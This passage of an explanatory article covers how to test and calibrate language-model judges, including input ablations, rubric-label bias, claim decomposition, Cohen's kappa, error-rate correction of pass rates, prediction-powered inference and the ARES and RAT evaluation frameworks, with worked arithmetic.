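| Llama-2-70B | 73.7% | 80.7% | 88.7% | 84.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.0% | 59.9% | 78.8% | 74.8% |

GPT-3.5-turbo did well above chance when it saw only the translation, probably because fluent translations tend to be accurate too. All three judges did best when given the reference but not the original. Adding the original made them worse, even though it contains the meaning the translation should convey, apparently because they compared texts in two languages poorly.

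The researchers summarised each field's contribution with a Shapley value, which averages the field's effect over the orders in which the fields could be added. With two fields, the value of the original is

½ × [(original − neither) + (both − reference)].

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is ½ × [(87.6 − 75.9) + (87.6 − 89.1)], or 5.1 points, and the reference contributes 6.6. From the average alone, a developer couldn't tell that the original adds 11.7 points on its own but subtracts 1.5 when the judge already has the reference. These models are old, and the results don't show how current ones use the original. But the design is still good for any judge with two optional fields, because it needs only four runs.

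### Changing labels and order

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested changes similar to renaming and moving a field. They relabelled the scores 1 to 5 as letters or Roman numerals, and they listed the rubric from 5 down to 1. Neither change affects what score a response deserves. With letters, GPT-4o changed its score for 18% to 20% of responses, depending on the dataset. With the reversed rubric, it changed 20% to 24% of its scores, and the small model Qwen3-8B changed up to 46%. These rates include any changes that would have occurred with an identical prompt.

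Most of GPT-4o's changes were by a single point, and they hardly affected its agreement with people. On BiGGen Bench, its correlation with human scores was 0.615 with the usual rubric, 0.623 with the reversed one and 0.606 with letters. An average over many responses can therefore be fairly stable even when a fifth of the individual scores change.

Adding a reference answer labelled as worth 5 points changed even more scores, between 35% and 49% across the five judges. These changes were mostly improvements, since agreement with people generally rose. References labelled 1 to 4 were riskier because DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give responses the same score as the reference. A sound judge would treat a 2-point reference as an example of what 2 points means and still give a good response a 5. The number of changed scores is therefore a useful warning only when the developer knows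 which scores should have changed.

### Breaking the response or the reference into claims

A judge may read the whole reference and still miss what the response leaves out. In one of Zhang's cases, the question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began in October 1928, but the response gives only the first date. A judge that breaks the response into claims finds that the reference supports its one claim and labels the response as supported. If the judge breaks the reference into claims instead, it finds that the response omits the October 1928 date and labels it as partially supported.

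Zhang compared four prompts on 400 rows from each of three datasets. Two prompts tell the judge to list the claims in one text and check them against the other, and a third asks for both checks. The holistic prompt gives the judge a rubric and tells it not to list claims. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Dataset | Judge | Response's claims | Holistic | Reference's claims | Both |
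|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| QAMPARI (answers are lists) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI (answers are lists) | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |

Listing the response's claims worked well when the wrong answers contradicted the reference, as in TruthfulQA, but badly when they were incomplete. Listing both sets of claims was worse on ASQA than listing only the reference's claims, and it used more tokens. Unlike the holistic prompt, the main prompt for listing the response's claims does not mention completeness. In a smaller test on ASQA, a version that did mention it still scored lower than the holistic prompts, with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 compared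 with 88% to 94%.

The ranking depends on whether the labels count an incomplete answer as a failure. Zhang labelled 60 rows by hand and counted nine of the incomplete ASQA answers as supported, because they were factually correct but not exhaustive. Under those labels, the order reversed for all three judges tested. Listing the response's claims came first, with 54 or 55 correct labels out of 60, and listing the reference's claims came last, with 50 to 52. The differences are small, and one person supplied the labels. Still, a developer should decide whether an incomplete answer counts as a failure before choosing what the judge lists.

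### Measuring agreement with people

These tests show whether a judge responds to its fields, but its verdicts could still be wrong. A developer needs human labels to check them. Suppose people and a judge both grade 260 responses.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| People fail | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 208 | 52 | 260 |

They agree on 232 responses, or 89%. But a judge that passed everything would agree on 200, or 77%, without reading anything. Cohen's kappa allows for this by estimating how many agreements would occur by chance. The judge passes 80% of all responses, so if its verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, it would pass 160 of the 200 that people passed. It would also fail 12 of the 60 that people failed. That makes 172 agreements by chance, and kappa is the share of the remaining 88 that the judge achieved:

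κ = (232 − 172) / (260 − 172) = 0.68.

The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used kappa to measure how closely 54 judges agreed with people. Three annotators and every judge compared the same 1,994 responses with gold answers. The annotators scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1. Their average kappa with one another, 0.801, was the benchmark for the judges.

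The researchers first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. A judge that always scores 0.3 points too low would correlate perfectly with the human scores but match none of them, so the second step used kappa to measure agreement. It accepted the 27 judges whose agreement with the annotators was no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' agreement with each other. GPT-4o failed this step with a kappa of 0.728, while some much smaller open models passed.

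This second test is fairly lenient. The lowest kappa among the 27 judges was 0.753, and only five reached 0.801. The standard deviation also comes from just three pairs of annotators.

A judge's agreement with people can exceed even 0.801. If each person independently gives the wrong verdict on 10% of pass-or-fail cases, two people agree on 82% of them, but a perfect judge agrees with each person on 90%. Four of the 27 judges agreed with people unusually often, and Han and colleagues leave open whether those judges are more reliable or just ignore subtleties. The arithmetic shows that they could be more reliable. It also shows that a judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still make as many mistakes as a single annotator.

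### Correcting the pass rate

The same table can correct a judge's pass rate for known errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the judge passes, here 190 of 200, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it fails, here 42 of 60, or 0.70. Let θ be the true pass rate, *p* the judge's pass rate, *q*<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity and *q*<sub>0</sub> the specificity. The judge passes some correct responses and some incorrect ones, so

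*p* = θ*q*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>) = θ(*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) + 1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1).

If the judge passes 80% of responses, the true rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

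A judge with these error rates overstates the pass rate of any system whose true rate is below about 86% and understates it for systems above that. It also shrinks the differences between systems, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 6.5.

A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 is a sign that the judge's error rates don't fit the system being scored. For example, the formula would give o3 a negative pass rate on FACTS Grounding.

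The correction also adds uncertainty, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + θ²*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1)²

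where *n* is the number of responses that only the judge grades, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses with human labels. With the 260 labels above and an unlimited number of judge verdicts, the 95% interval is about 77% ± 5.5 points. That is wider than the ±5.1 points from ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where human labels alone gave more precise estimates than the corrected verdicts of any of the seven judges they tested. On the easier benchmark AlpacaEval, correcting the verdicts of GPT-4.1-mini was the better choice.

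### Combining human labels with judge scores

A more efficient method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. This is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose that people pass 76.9% of the labelled responses, the judge passes 80% of the same responses, and the judge passes 82% of several thousand others. On the labelled responses, the judge was 3.1 points too generous, so the estimate is 82 − 3.1, or 78.9%. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight of the judge's verdicts when they are a poor guide to the human ones:

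estimate = human rate on labelled responses + λ × (judge's rate on the others − judge's rate on labelled responses).

The original method sets λ to 1, but the best λ for the judge above is about 0.72. The next table compares the methods, assuming that the 260 labelled responses are a random sample from the system under test and that judge verdicts are unlimited.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
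| Correction formula | ± 5.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 5.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 4.0 points |
| PPI++ | ± 3.7 points |

ARES (Saad-Falcon et al., 2023) applies prediction-powered inference to systems that answer from retrieved documents. It has a language model write questions and answers from a collection of passages. To make bad examples, it pairs questions with the wrong passages or answers, or has the model write answers that contradict the passage. It then trains three small judges, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance, and combines their verdicts on many responses with 150 to 300 human labels.

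Human labels can correct for a weak judge's errors. On one set of conversations, the faithfulness judge was right only 62.5% of the time. With 200 human labels, ARES still estimated that 47.8% of the answers were faithful, close to the true figure of 45.8%. On real question-answering systems, ARES's confidence intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, and they contained the true value more than 95% of the time. ARES did much worse when its judges were applied to other languages or to code.

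ARES ranked nine simulated systems using 300 human labels, compared with 1,350 when people labelled 150 responses from each system. Reusing labels across systems saves work but can introduce errors. Suppose the labels come from an older system with a true pass rate of 50%. The judge above would pass 62.5% of its responses, overstating the pass rate by 12.5 points. Subtracting 12.5 points from the new system's 80% gives 67.5%, which is more than 9 points too low. The correction formula still gives 77%, provided the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems.

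That condition can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
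| Correction formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19. The judge was much less accurate on Gemma's answers, with a Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The formula divides by *J*, so a small *J* greatly magnifies any error. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

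Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models. When a judge has several target fields, its error rates on responses may be a poor guide to how well it scores contexts, so each kind of task needs its own labels.

### Combining retrieval and answer judgments

Correcting each score separately ignores how the scores are related. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model of three events together: whether the search found everything needed (*R*), whether the system declined to answer (*A*), and whether its answer was correct (*T*). The model multiplies the probability of *R*, the probability of *A* given *R*, and the probability of *T* given both. These probabilities are used to calculate how often the answering model behaved properly,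 by declining when the search failed or answering correctly when it succeeded.

On one set of questions, three answering models with the same search step gave correct answers 23.9%, 24.2% and 24.3% of the time, but responded properly in 16.4%, 41.4% and 49.6% of cases. A proper response is a correct answer when the search succeeds, or declining to answer when it fails. The search succeeded for 34.7% of the questions. When it failed, the model with the highest rate of proper responses declined 51.3% of the time, and the model with the lowest rate declined 3.9% of the time. When the search succeeded, the model with the highest rate answered 94% of the time, and 49.4% of those answers were correct. Its rate of proper responses is therefore 0.653 × 0.513 + 0.347 × 0.94 × 0.494, or 49.6%.

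The model can also include judges' verdicts. It estimates how often each combination of retrieval and answer verdicts occurs in each true situation, so it doesn't assume that the two judgments err independently. Von Däniken and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, which graded too leniently. For one system, it passed 57% of the answers, although only 30% were correct. Its sensitivity was 0.88 and its specificity 0.57, so the correction formula gives (0.57 + 0.57 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.57 − 1), or 31%, close to the true 30%.

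The judge added little precision. Adding 5,000 cases with only judge verdicts to 200 cases with human labels narrowed the 95% interval for proper behaviour from 9.4 to 8.0 points, and the one for correct answers from 12.5 to 11.5. The average error hardly changed.

The benefit grew with the number of human labels, and the best kind of label depended on what was being estimated. Labelling answers is best for estimating how often answers are correct, and labelling retrieval is usually best for estimating how often the system behaves properly. A program can detect when this system declines, so knowing whether retrieval succeeded is enough to judge its behaviour in three of the four possible cases. The answer itself needs checking only if retrieval succeeded and the system answered.
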